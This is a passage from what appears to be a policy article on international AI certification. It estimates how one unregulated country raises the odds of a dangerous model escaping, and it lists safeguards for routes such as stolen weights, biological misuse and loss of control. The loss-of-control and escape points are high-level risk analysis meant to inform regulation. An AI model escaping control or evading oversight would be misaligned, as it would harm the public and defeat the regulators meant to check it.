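Certification would be well worth having, even with one country missing. But if developers who dislike the rules move to the tenth country, its chance of an escape might rise to 30 per cent:

**1 − 0.99^9 × 0.70 ≈ 36 per cent**

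If nine of ten countries regulate AI and developers move to the tenth, almost all the benefit of regulation is lost. The IAIO's trade bans would help prevent this, because a company that moved would lose its customers in the other nine countries. A developer that gives its models away or relies on government funding would have much less to lose by moving. The tenth country may also have strategic reasons to stay outside the IAIO that no trade ban could outweigh.

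Partial membership is therefore less useful for AI than for carbon. If countries responsible for 60 per cent of emissions cut them by a tenth, the world's total falls by 6 per cent even if the others cut nothing. But a single copy of a dangerous model, published from a non-member country, can undo years of precautions elsewhere.

Certification can still give governments and companies time to prepare. If developers in a country outside the system are a year behind, everyone else has a year to repair software and prepare for an outbreak before an equally capable model appears without safeguards. The delay helps only if governments and companies use it, and the shrinking gap between open and closed models suggests that it may be shorter than a year.

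### What each route would need

- **Open weights:** Developers would have to test each model with its safeguards removed before publishing it.
- **Stolen weights:** National regulators would have to set security standards that can withstand foreign intelligence services, and test whether developers meet them.
- **Attacks from abroad:** Likely targets would have to repair known weaknesses faster, with police cooperation against the criminals behind the attacks.
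- **Biological misuse:** Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers and sequences, whichever AI model the customer used.
- **Internal use:** The state of development would need a law that applies from the start of training and lets inspectors enter the company.
- **Loss of control:** Developers would have to keep incident logs and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst cases, as METR has urged, according to The Decoder.
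- **Military programmes:** Governments would need a separate arms-control agreement, with checks that rival armed forces could accept.
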